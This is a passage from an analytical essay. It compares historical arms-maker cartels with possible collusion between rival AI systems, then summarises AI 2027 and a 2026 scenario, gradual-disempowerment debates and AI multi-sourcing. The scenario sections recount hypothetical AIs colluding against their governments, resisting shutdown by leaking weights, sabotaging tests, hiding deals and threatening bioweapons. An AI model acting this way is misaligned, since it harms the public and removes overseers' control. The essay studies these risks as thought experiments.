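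Du Pont argued in court that the later agreements were genuine exchanges of technology and that the territories were a by-product. Ryan accepted that the companies may have wanted each other's inventions, but pointed out that they could have shared them without dividing the world. Until 1934, a company that licensed an invention gave up the right to use it in its partner's territory. McGowan himself had called the 1920 agreement "a camouflage". Du Pont's chief lawyer recalled that the company had put its arrangements on a legal footing in 1913, on the understanding that neither side would do anything the 1907 agreement had forbidden.

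The companies also kept information from their governments. In 1924 German firms began making and exporting military powder, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. The Nye Committee reports that Nobel and Du Pont both knew, but nobody informed the State Department. Du Pont officials said the violation was allowed because the British and German chemical companies had such close commercial relations. This is the closest parallel in the evidence from the period to AIs allying against their own factions, although the companies only kept quiet about a former enemy's rearmament and did not sabotage their own side's weapons.

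### Why the agreements lasted

Patents made the agreements easier to keep. They gave the companies a respectable reason to divide territories, and gave each company something the other would lose if the agreement ended. They also made cheating easier to detect. Vickers owed Electric Boat a payment on every submarine, so it had to report its orders. It told Electric Boat about the contract for HMS *Clyde* and asked it not to make the news public, because the Admiralty could still cancel. AIs on opposite sides of a war would probably find it much harder to check on each other.

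Sharing profits reduced the temptation to cheat. Suppose that AI systems X and Y each collect 40 a round and, like the explosives companies in South America, pool their income and split it equally. X then gains nothing by undercutting Y, even in the last round, because it would collect nearly 80 and have to give Y half. Under the 1907 rule, X would pay Y half of the increase and keep 60. If undercutting started a price war, X would do better to stay in the alliance as long as it valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Without sharing, it would have to value the next round at least half as much.

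Both results assume that X compensates Y after cheating it. The AIs would also need rewards they could share, which is possible with computing time but difficult with a promise not to shut one of them down.

The few large producers dealt with each other repeatedly. Du Pont's view, in a letter that Ryan quotes, was that expanding in certain directions was bad business if it would bring "a boomerang of retaliation". Du Pont and Nobel were also partners in Canada, in Chile and in the car industry, so a quarrel over gunpowder could have cost them money elsewhere.

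Each company gave up fairly little by reserving the home markets, because tariffs and distance already made the other's territory hard to enter. Similarly, an AI X would give up almost nothing by promising not to poach faction B if B were locked in to its own AI and could not switch to X anyway.

Changes in the market strained the agreements without ending them. In the early 1920s Du Pont began selling nitrocellulose powder in Europe, partly because US Army officers wanted it to keep its factories running. Nobel protested that this broke the spirit of their understanding. Du Pont replied that it was only taking over customers the Germans had supplied before the war. The companies argued for months and competed for a while, then settled on the 1925 division of the European market. Ryan concluded that neither had really given up the idea of dividing the territory, and that they had been arguing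 over how to do it.

War was more disruptive. Du Pont and Nobel went on cooperating after 1914, but their countries ended up on the same side. The German companies, which had joined the agreements of 1897 and 1907, dropped out and did not return to negotiations until 1924. The agreements are therefore good evidence that suppliers to rival states can cooperate in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that they can do so while those states are at war with each other.

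### What governments could do

Governments were the only lawful customers for most heavy weapons, and they could make some weapons themselves. The US Army made its own rifles and field guns, and the Navy built half of its battleships. A state factory gives a government an alternative to private suppliers and lets it learn what a weapon costs to make. A faction's own open-weight model could similarly limit what an AI supplier demands.

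State factories help less when a government suddenly needs far more weapons. *Armaments Firms, the State* reports that British state factories' naval orders for guns and munitions rose from £1.2 million in 1907–08 to £1.5 million in 1913–14, while private companies' orders rose from £0.8 million to £5.2 million, increasing their share from 40 to 78 per cent. By the 1930s, Britain's state factories made no armour plate, heavy naval guns or aircraft, so the government had no check of its own on the price of its most expensive weapons. Patents could also limit state production. At times Electric Boat refused to let the US government build its type of submarine in navy yards.

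Export controls were less effective. Congress banned arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay only in 1934, and a grand jury then indicted an aircraft company for breaking the ban. American and European companies also evaded an embargo on China. Governments had mixed motives, because exports kept factories open for the next war. The Nye Committee found that the US War Department cared more about keeping factories open than about protecting military secrets.

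### The charge that they caused wars

The committee found many examples of companies profiting from fear. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, a shipyard's president asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a discredited story about a threat from Japan. Electric Boat's president recognised that the arms Peru wanted would not ensure victory over Chile and were more likely to cause a conflict, but the sale went ahead.

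Companies supplying opposite sides could also share a dislike of peace. Electric Boat was supplying Peru while Vickers was supplying Chile. After the two countries settled a territorial dispute, Electric Boat's vice-president complained to a senior manager at Vickers about the "pernicious activities" of the State Department, which had helped to reconcile the two countries.

None of this proves that a company started a war. The committee conceded in its report that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started any war, though it added that wars rarely have a single cause. Some of the evidence of influence also consists of boasts. An agent for American shipbuilders claimed credit for the failure of the 1927 disarmament conference in Geneva, but he had reason to exaggerate to the people who paid him.

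All seven members accepted the main findings, including those on bribery and resistance to disarmament, but they split over the remedy. Papers Past's *Munition Makers* reports that in April 1936 Nye and three others recommended that the government take over the industry, while the other three preferred strict regulation. By then the Senate had cut off the committee's money, after Nye suggested that the late President Wilson had withheld information from Congress before the United States entered the war. The industry stayed private, but the inquiry encouraged Congress to pass three neutrality acts.

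The Nye Committee found licences and price-fixing among arms makers and, in its words, a world "partitioned by parties at interest". The U.S. Senate's historians write that it found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy among them. That is fair on the charge that arms makers caused wars, but too generous about their dealings over prices and territories.

Britain's Royal Commission on the arms trade, which sat in 1935 and 1936, was less critical of the companies. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1937), a minister quoted its conclusions that the evidence did not establish British firms had stirred up war scares, controlled the press or formed price rings. But the commission also said it had not investigated the alleged evils in detail. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP who wanted to abolish the private trade, told Parliament that two of the commission's members had spent a few hours with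 the files of a single company, Vickers-Armstrongs. Even that search uncovered a plan to offer a foreign head of state a £50,000 bribe.

The commission's failure to find price rings is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Companies that had agreed to keep their arrangements secret were unlikely to volunteer them. The American investigators learned more because they could demand correspondence.

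The commission unanimously rejected nationalisation but wanted much stricter control, including a supply minister, limits on profits and tighter export licences, as The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explains. The government welcomed the rejection of nationalisation but declined most of the commission's other proposals. The Spectator's *The Trade in Arms* (1937) calls this technique "admirably simple and effective".

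Historians writing during the Cold War tended to dismiss the Senate inquiry as a naive hunt for villains who caused wars. Coulter, in *The Senate Munitions Inquiry of the 1930s*, argues that it did much more than that, examining how government agencies, companies, unions and banks had become tied together. On this view, the inquiry's lasting value is what it revealed about those ties rather than the accusation that made it famous.

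The companies' agreements on price and territory are much better documented than any role the companies had in causing wars. The explosives makers renewed theirs for about forty years, and the submarine builders' agreement was more than thirty years old when the Senate exposed it. These agreements were profitable in peacetime too. Two AIs could similarly keep their demands on both factions high without wanting the factions to fight.

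## Two scenarios in which rival AIs strike a deal

In two published scenarios about future AI, systems serving rival powers divide up outer space, much as the explosives makers divided up the gunpowder trade. The scenarios are thought experiments in which the AIs' behavior is invented, so they can't show that real systems would behave this way. But they are detailed enough to show what each AI has to bargain with and what would have to be true for a deal to hold.

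The better known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, and its dates are illustrative. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The other is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), whose main author signs as Steven. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped shape it, and Steven borrowed part of the ending from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios are not independent.

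### The deals in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 has leverage because America could lose its lead to DeepCent without it. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each outcome.

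In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned and recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs want somewhat different things but agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains control of factories and robots.

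In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

DeepCent-2 does surprisingly well in this ending, given that Agent-5 is much more intelligent by the time they make the treaty. AI 2027 explains only that the AIs didn't want to fight each other. DeepCent-2's leverage presumably comes from the damage it could do with China's new weapons, because Agent-5 hardly needs its help.

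In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a more transparent model, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. But the government has other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is aligned and far more intelligent than any human.

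In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China and asks for an offer. It has a lot to offer in return, because Chinese leaders trust it and have built it into their government and army. It wants resources for endless research and has little interest in Earth. The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also receives a few extra per cent for letting the Americans replace the Chinese government, which falls in a bloodless coup in 2030.

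Neither AI trusts the other, so they too rely on Consensus-1. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries install them under what looks like an ordinary peace treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

Replacing the chips gradually protects both sides. If one AI breaks the agreement when Consensus-1 runs on 30 per cent of its country's machines, it has to fight that 30 per cent as well as everything the other country has.

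### Agent-4's leverage in the 2026 scenario

The 2026 scenario changes two main things. Two other American companies start out only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with DeepCent's misaligned model. Meanwhile, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival American model, Elara-3, test each other. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, which has by then helped DeepCent's own model, now called Deep-2, become nearly as capable. Agent-4 now has little leverage over either country, because each can get similar help from another model.

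Other governments have no comparable model. Agent-4 leaks its weights online and writes to leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States. In return, it asks only that they run it, which would give it computing power, a way into military systems and the attention of powerful people.

The United States tries to undercut this offer. It sets aside 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that want it and gives them access to Elara-3 if they let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. It threatens countries that use Agent-4 with trade restrictions, and offers its closest allies limited votes on how it develops AI. All of those allies accept, and some other countries take the computing power. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

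Elara-3 fails to win these countries over mainly because the United States controls it. Washington doesn't promise them access to later models and could cut off the current one in a dispute. A second supplier does little to improve a faction's outside option if it belongs to the rival the faction fears. Letting these countries run Elara-3 on their own machines might have attracted more of them, but the United States would then have lost control of its best model.

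Agent-4 also creates demand for its help. It secretly assists hackers and terrorists. Governments that use it for policing then see crime fall sharply. As international tension rises, many of these governments let it choose targets for drones and missiles.

### How the weaker AIs win three quarters of space

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. They expect to lose their advantage soon because the United States has more computing power for improving Elara-3. In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further, so the AIs don't get the world war that would have given them their best chance.

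Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3 instead and threaten to use the conventional and biological weapons they have built up. In return for peace, they want most of space and are willing to leave Earth to Elara-3. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any country hosting Agent-4.

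Three quarters of space is a lot for two AIs that would probably lose a war. But the two sides value Earth and space differently, so the contest isn't positional and a deal is possible. Suppose Elara-3's side has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and values winning everything at 100 and losing at zero. Fighting is then worth 90 to it, before subtracting anything for the people killed. If people value a safe Earth and a quarter of space at 95, Elara-3 should take the deal.

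But Agent-4 and Deep-2 should accept much less. If they value space in proportion to how much they get, they should prefer any certain share above 10 per cent to a 10 per cent chance of all of it. Elara-3 could therefore have held out for far more than a quarter. Steven thinks it didn't because it dislikes both risk and bloodshed, and the other two know it. An aligned AI may be a weak negotiator against an opponent that doesn't mind killing people.

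Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal. The other AIs tell their governments only about an arms control treaty. Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements, but making enough chips for it will take nearly a year. For the first few months of the treaty, countries have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Data centres gradually reopen once inspectors have devices to confirm that nobody is training AI there.

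### What the deals depend on

| Ending | AIs making the deal | Aligned AI | Outcome for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Agent-5, DeepCent-2 | None | Almost everyone dies |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Safer-4, DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 | Humans keep Earth and most of space; China's government falls |
| 2026 scenario | Elara-3, Agent-4, Deep-2 | Elara-3 | Humans keep Earth and a quarter of space; China's government falls |

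Both endings of *AI 2027* include a misaligned DeepCent-2 and an enforcer called Consensus-1, but people survive only in the ending where the American AI is aligned. If Elara-3 were misaligned, nobody in the 2026 negotiations would have a reason to ask for Earth on humanity's behalf.

However, an aligned AI mainly protects the people it serves. Safer-4 and Elara-3 both help overthrow the Chinese government. If China's AI had been loyal to Beijing, it would not have betrayed its government for a share of space, and the two countries would have had to negotiate over their real differences. Steven expects that having more leading developers would make both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely, and is unsure whether that helps overall.

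The deals also require some secrecy, but not much. In the slowdown ending, the White House knows that DeepCent-2 has betrayed China, and it benefits from keeping quiet. Beijing probably wouldn't believe a warning anyway. American diplomats have already told Chinese officials that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and offered tests to prove it. China ran the tests on its own machines and DeepCent-2 passed, perhaps because it had sabotaged the tests. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that lie detectors for humans wouldn't resolve the dispute either, because China would distrust American ones and DeepCent-2 could rig Chinese ones.

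If China could read its AI's messages and trust its own tests, DeepCent-2 would lose its leverage before it could make a deal. In the race ending, cutting off private messages between the AIs might not be enough, because the two governments openly ask their AIs to design Consensus-1 together. The governments would also need to understand the design well enough to see whose interests it served.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post points out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove to Elara-3 that they have dangerous weapons while hiding them from everyone else. The more they reveal, the easier it becomes for the United States to find and destroy the weapons.

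Without a trusted enforcer, each AI would expect the other to break the deal as soon as it was strong enough. Agent-4 and Deep-2 manage without an enforcer at first, because neither can seize power alone. That stops working once Elara-3 is involved, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to defeat them both. Without Consensus-1, the world would have to keep relying on mass surveillance and data centre inspections, which the AIs think are too expensive to last. If those failed, the deal would collapse and the two AIs would go back to planning a takeover.

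Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that rival AIs could build such an enforcer. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 would have to check a design by a much cleverer partner with a strong incentive to cheat, and both AIs would have to finish before the humans became suspicious. Gatlen estimates a roughly 90 per cent chance that extracting Agent-5's values accurately would take more than a year, but describes such figures as intuition.

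Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery to a fight. Suppose a fight had a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10 per cent chance of DeepCent-2 winning. If they instead drew lots, with an 80 per cent chance for Agent-5 and 20 per cent for DeepCent-2, each would double its chance of surviving. But the loser would have to let the winner delete it, and Gatlen concedes that nobody could enforce that either.

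The last assumption is that the leading models are close in capability. In the 2026 scenario, the United States can give up Agent-4 because Elara-3 isn't far behind. If Elara-3 had been a year behind, officials would have faced something like the choice that split the committee 6–4 in *AI 2027*. Gatlen finds it inconsistent that DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain in that story while other American companies barely matter. The 2026 scenario largely answers this objection.

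A small gap also helps the weaker AI bargain. In early 2028 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's model speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. With a much wider gap, Safer-4 might have been able to disable China's systems without giving DeepCent-2 anything. If DeepCent-2 had been ahead, it could have demanded most of space.

### Doubts about the 2026 ending

Some readers doubt that governments would behave as the 2026 scenario requires. One thinks Washington would secretly keep Agent-4 as a weapon, which would preserve much of the AI's leverage. Another doubts that the public would push for a shutdown, because most people couldn't tell Agent-4 from its predecessor in an ordinary chat. The commenter who raised the problem of hidden weapons also questions whether other countries would sign the treaty without wondering why the United States was giving up its advantage.

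Kokotajlo finds the move from crisis to treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. Steven thinks it is just as plausible that the deal would collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

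Steven also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which Consensus-1 protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. Steven can't tell whether the problems came from a lack of imagination or from something real about how AIs would have to make deals. So the reappearance of Consensus-1 is weak evidence that rival AIs would need an enforcer like it.

The group does not recommend any of these endings. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats consider a treaty in December 2027, seven months before the AIs make theirs. They fail to agree because neither government wants to appear to give in or trusts the technology for detecting violations. In the group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the governments succeed. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development, and superintelligence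 arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would continue developing AI slowly under the plan. The governments would thus settle their terms before either side's AI was powerful enough to negotiate in their place.

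## Less leverage for each AI, more dependence on AI overall

Two factions can be safe from the demands of any one AI and still be unable to manage without AI. An AI's leverage depends on how much a faction would lose without that particular AI, while total dependence is how much people would lose if all AI help disappeared at once from their hospitals, power grids, tax offices and armies. Competition reduces each AI's leverage but may increase total dependence, because people are more willing to rely on help that is cheap and easy to replace.

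### How leverage falls while dependence grows

In the running example, suppose several equally good AIs offer their help for free and both factions accept. Neither faction gains an advantage, and either would fall behind if it alone stopped using AI, but neither would be worse off if both stopped.

Now suppose both factions also let AI take over work outside the contest, such as running hospitals and water supplies. They move the people who did this work to other jobs and stop training replacements. The services are as good as before, but without any AI help each faction would lose 30 on top of whatever happened in the contest. If every AI withdrew, the two factions would now lose 60 in total, although either faction can still replace any single AI without losing anything.

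| Event | A's loss while people keep their skills | A's loss after the skills lapse |
|---|---|---|
| One AI leaves A and another takes over | 0 | 0 |
| All AIs leave both factions | 0 | 30 |
| All AIs leave A but not B | 40 | 70 |

The last row also shows what A would lose by giving up AI while B kept it. A already stood to lose a lot by stopping alone, and it now stands to lose more.

The factions might let this happen even if they understood the risk. Suppose A can move its backup hospital and water staff to the war effort, which raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55 if B keeps its own backup staff in place. A gains 5. If q is the probability of a general withdrawal, A also has an expected loss of 30q, so the move is worthwhile whenever q is below one sixth. The same is true if B has already moved its staff, because moving A's staff then raises A from 45 to 50. If q is 0.1, both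 factions give up their backup staff and each ends up with 47, though each would have had 50 if both had kept them.

Dependence on AI creates leverage only if somebody can withdraw all the help, as an alliance of AIs might. Threatening to stop work for both factions was useless to an alliance before the skills lapsed, but the threat is now worth up to 60. The factions' best defence against an alliance is to agree that each will dismiss its AI whenever the other's walks out. This defence also gets weaker, because each faction now loses 30 by keeping the agreement. An alliance that could also threaten to help only one side could demand up to 70 from each faction, or 140 in total, which is more than the prize the factions are fighting over.

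The factions can suffer from their dependence even if no AI demands anything. Suppose both governments learn that every available AI is misaligned. At first they could have agreed to switch them all off without losing anything, but now they would lose 60, so they might keep using systems they know to be dangerous.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI seizes power and the AIs never collude. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't ignore them for long.

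As AI replaces human labour and thought, governments and companies need people less. People's votes and purchases also lose some of their force, because people whose work nobody needs are easier to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. Existing institutions also reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The effects spread from one part of society to another, for example when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence laws. People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens.

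Competition drives much of this. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to its rivals, and states put similar pressure on one another. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. The factions in the example could therefore lose some skills before any AI was good enough to replace them.

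Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the world's resources but may still be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become severe without much complaint.

Many critics accept that AI could weaken ordinary people but doubt that everyone would lose power. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter thought power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with openly misaligned AIs. The commenter argued that if shareholders still own the companies that AIs run, they should get the profits, and asked how they would ever lose their purchasing power. A co-author replied that they had little idea what the companies they owned shares in were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens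 in their own firms. The commenter answered that companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway.

The commenter has the stronger argument where a country is at peace and its courts work. But the objection depends on several conditions, including that AIs don't gain strong rights of their own and that there is no hot global war. The second condition may not hold if the two factions are at war. And if power did end up with a few people on each side, most people in both factions would still have lost their influence.

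Another objection is that AIs loyal to their users would prevent the problem, because a user could ask what was going to happen and, if it was bad, what to do about it. One reply in the same discussion is that an AI that follows people's preferences won't make them wiser, and that people often prefer not to think about distant problems. Rivalry makes it even harder to act on a warning. A loyal adviser could tell A how dependent it was becoming and still have to advise it against giving up AI unless B did too. The adviser would be more useful if it could help A reach an agreement with B.

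People might also lose only part of their influence. Another commenter quotes an example from Paul Christiano in which unaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans hold the rest and spend only a tenth. The AI might then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence, and people would keep the other 90 per cent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every change reinforces the next and nobody meaningfully opposes them. People have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies, so Jedlička expects AI development to branch and sometimes reverse, perhaps after serious social conflict. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends.

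Rivalry limits what such resistance can achieve, though. If a protest movement forced A's army to give up AI and B's army kept it, A would lose 40. Resistance is more promising outside the contest. A loses at most 5 in the example by keeping human staff in the hospitals, and doing so protects it from most of the harm of a general withdrawal.

### Competing AIs as a check on one another

The opposing view is that many competing AIs leave people better placed than one dominant AI would. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* extends his proposal for rival critics to the running of a whole organisation, which would divide a large task into four jobs:

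- Several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems in it.
- Specialised AI agents carry out the plan in small steps, competing on reliability, cost and speed.
- Other specialised systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

This arrangement should keep each AI's leverage low, because people can replace any of the parts. It also leaves the main decisions to people. But people who can judge the plans only with the help of other AIs would be helpless if all the AIs stopped, and their total dependence on AI could be as high as before.

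Whether that matters depends on what people want to control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Patients have similar control when they choose a treatment they couldn't carry out themselves. But they still need someone to provide it, and having several surgeons to choose from doesn't help if none of them will operate.

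Drexler's argument conflicts with *Gradual Disempowerment* less than it seems to. He proposes competition between AIs that work for the same people, whereas the pressure to replace human workers comes largely from competition between the people, companies and states that use AI. He doesn't recommend competition between users as a source of security. In his online essay series *AI Prospects*, he warns against betting the future on winning an AI arms race and argues that uncertainty about military AI favours cooperation. He also suggests that AI could expand resources so much that rivals would have less reason to fight over them, though dividing them would still be zero-sum. If he is right, two rival factions would have less at stake in a contest and less reason to fear falling behind.

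*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, lists some questions he says little about, including how concentrated the economy might become when only a few companies can afford very large models, and how a world full of highly capable AI might go badly wrong. Both questions matter here because a faction can replace its AI only while someone else offers another.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make a broader case for decentralised approaches in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They begin with James Madison's argument that those who design a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. The same reasoning counts against a single dominant AI, since nothing else would be strong enough to restrain it. Rival AIs could restrain each other, but that wouldn't necessarily keep people in charge. Madison was designing a government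 of people over people, in which the officials who checked one another were themselves citizens.

Some supporters of competition would also give AIs property and contract rights, so that even a misaligned AI could get more by trading than by fighting. This argument is stronger when people and AIs need each other. An AI that relies on people to maintain its data centres has good reason not to fight them. But if robots take over the maintenance while people lose the skills to manage without AI, only the people will still be dependent. Giving AIs these rights also conflicts directly with the LessWrong discussion, where the paper's author expected the condition about AI rights to fail first. An AI that owns property can spend money without any human owner, so the argument that profits must return to human shareholders no longer covers it.

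Mowshowitz sees competition itself as the main danger. In the scenario in his *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, people hand more and more decisions to autonomous AIs with goals such as making as much money as possible. The AIs compete, and people lose control of events and of a growing share of real resources. Laws could in principle prevent this, but companies that gain from replacing people would use their influence to oppose such laws. Each AI in this scenario may be entirely replaceable, because its replacement would face the same incentives.

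### Reliance and fallbacks in 2026

On 3 September 2026, three leading AI services failed at about the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for about half an hour. Infrastructure problems disrupted Anthropic's Claude the same morning, and some services for SpaceXAI's Grok were down for about three and a half hours. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but that all three services failing at once is unusual.

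For a few hours, some users experienced something close to a general withdrawal of AI. SpaceXAI said a failure at its data centre in Memphis had also affected other companies that use its computing power, but nobody has confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or a sign of a hidden shared dependency. If rival AIs run in the same buildings, a faction that can switch freely between them may still lose them all at once. The outages were too short to show what would happen after a week without AI.

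In software, the clearest danger is that people stop understanding the systems they are responsible for. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that AI tools can change software faster than people can check or fully understand the changes. Her article follows two failures in November 2026, when Microsoft's office services went down for about a day and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours. Neither has been linked to AI. In both cases, a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards missed. The failures still show how disruptive it is to lose a widely used system.

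AI research may be where reliance is growing fastest. If METR's tentative estimate is right, most of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from AI assistance, so the company would slow down a great deal without it. But its researchers may not have lost any skills, and they might only return to their earlier pace. In that case, the example's figure of 30 would not apply to them.

The evidence on government and defence is much thinner. An agency that struggles to find every product using DeepSeek's models is unlikely to know what it would lose without any AI. For armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might decline so gradually that nobody notices until it is gone. This argument does not measure how much armies rely on AI now.

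Surveys suggest that few businesses have prepared well. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT security and audit professionals, only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. More than half did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. In separate ISACA figures, 21 per cent said they could do it within half an hour.

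Both sets of figures are about stopping AI, which is easier than working without it. ISACA's *The AI security gap* argues that organisations need fallback options and tested procedures, not just written policies. Organisations may be too confident in their preparations. CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026) describes a survey of 301 IT managers in which 94 per cent trusted their recovery plans to cover failures of AI agents, but only 41 per cent had significantly changed their planning as they adopted more AI. Keepit sells data backup, so it has an interest in finding such a gap.

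### Measuring dependence

Two tests would distinguish healthy competition from growing dependence on AI. In a switching test, an organisation replaces its AI with a rival's and records the cost and the delay, which shows how much leverage its current supplier has. In an unplugging test, it turns off all AI for a day or a week and records how much work its people can still do. Competition is healthy if switching gets easier over the years and people continue to work well without AI. If switching gets easier but people can do less without AI, the organisation is becoming less dependent on its supplier but more dependent on AI overall.

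The right comparison for an organisation that loses its AI is how well it did before it had AI. Suppose a faction's hospitals provided care worth 30 without AI and provide care worth 45 with it. If the AI is withdrawn and the staff have kept their skills, care falls by 15, which leaves patients no worse off than before the hospitals had AI. If the skills are gone, care falls by the full 45, but only 30 of that is due to lost human ability. Recovery time also matters, because a hospital that can retrain its staff in a month is much safer than one that needs ten years.

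Neither test shows who is making the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can keep formal authority after they have lost effective influence. It counts this loss as permanent disempowerment only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. If officials rarely reject an AI's advice, that could be a sign of lost influence, but it could also just mean that the advice is good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, likewise argues that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself. A more informative test would be to slip deliberate mistakes into the advice and see whether officials catch them without another AI's help.

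Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide measures, such as the share of national income that goes to AI, counted separately from the shares that go to workers and owners of capital. Tracking them for years could reveal a decline too slow to notice from month to month.

Warring factions would struggle to run the unplugging test. An army that turned off its AI for a week would be vulnerable that week, and if the results leaked, the enemy would learn where the army was weakest. The factions could run the test in peacetime, or agree to switch off their AIs at the same time. The longer they waited, the more a joint test would harm them both.

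## Buying from several AI suppliers on purpose

A faction can reduce its dependence on any one AI system through multi-sourcing, which means deliberately keeping several independent suppliers so that none is indispensable. This is the usual remedy for lock-in, and it does not require the enemy's agreement. Suppose system X works for faction A, and A would lose 20 by switching to system Y unprepared. If A and X are equally strong bargainers, X gets 10. If A prepares Y in advance and so reduces the loss from switching to 2, X gets only 1. The preparation is worth up to 9 to A even if A never switches, and up to 18 if X can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

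### What a second supplier needs

A needs more than a contract with Y to be able to use it as a substitute for X. A needs to have tested Y on its own work, because public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model plans a campaign. A must also keep its data in a format Y can read and connect its software through an interface that X doesn't control. Y needs enough spare computing power to take over X's share of the work.

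Security clearance can be the slowest step. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it got clearance for classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The engineers who install and maintain the second system need clearance too.

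The last requirement is to rehearse switching. A test at a single headquarters could expose undocumented dependencies, such as a supply program that calls X in the background.

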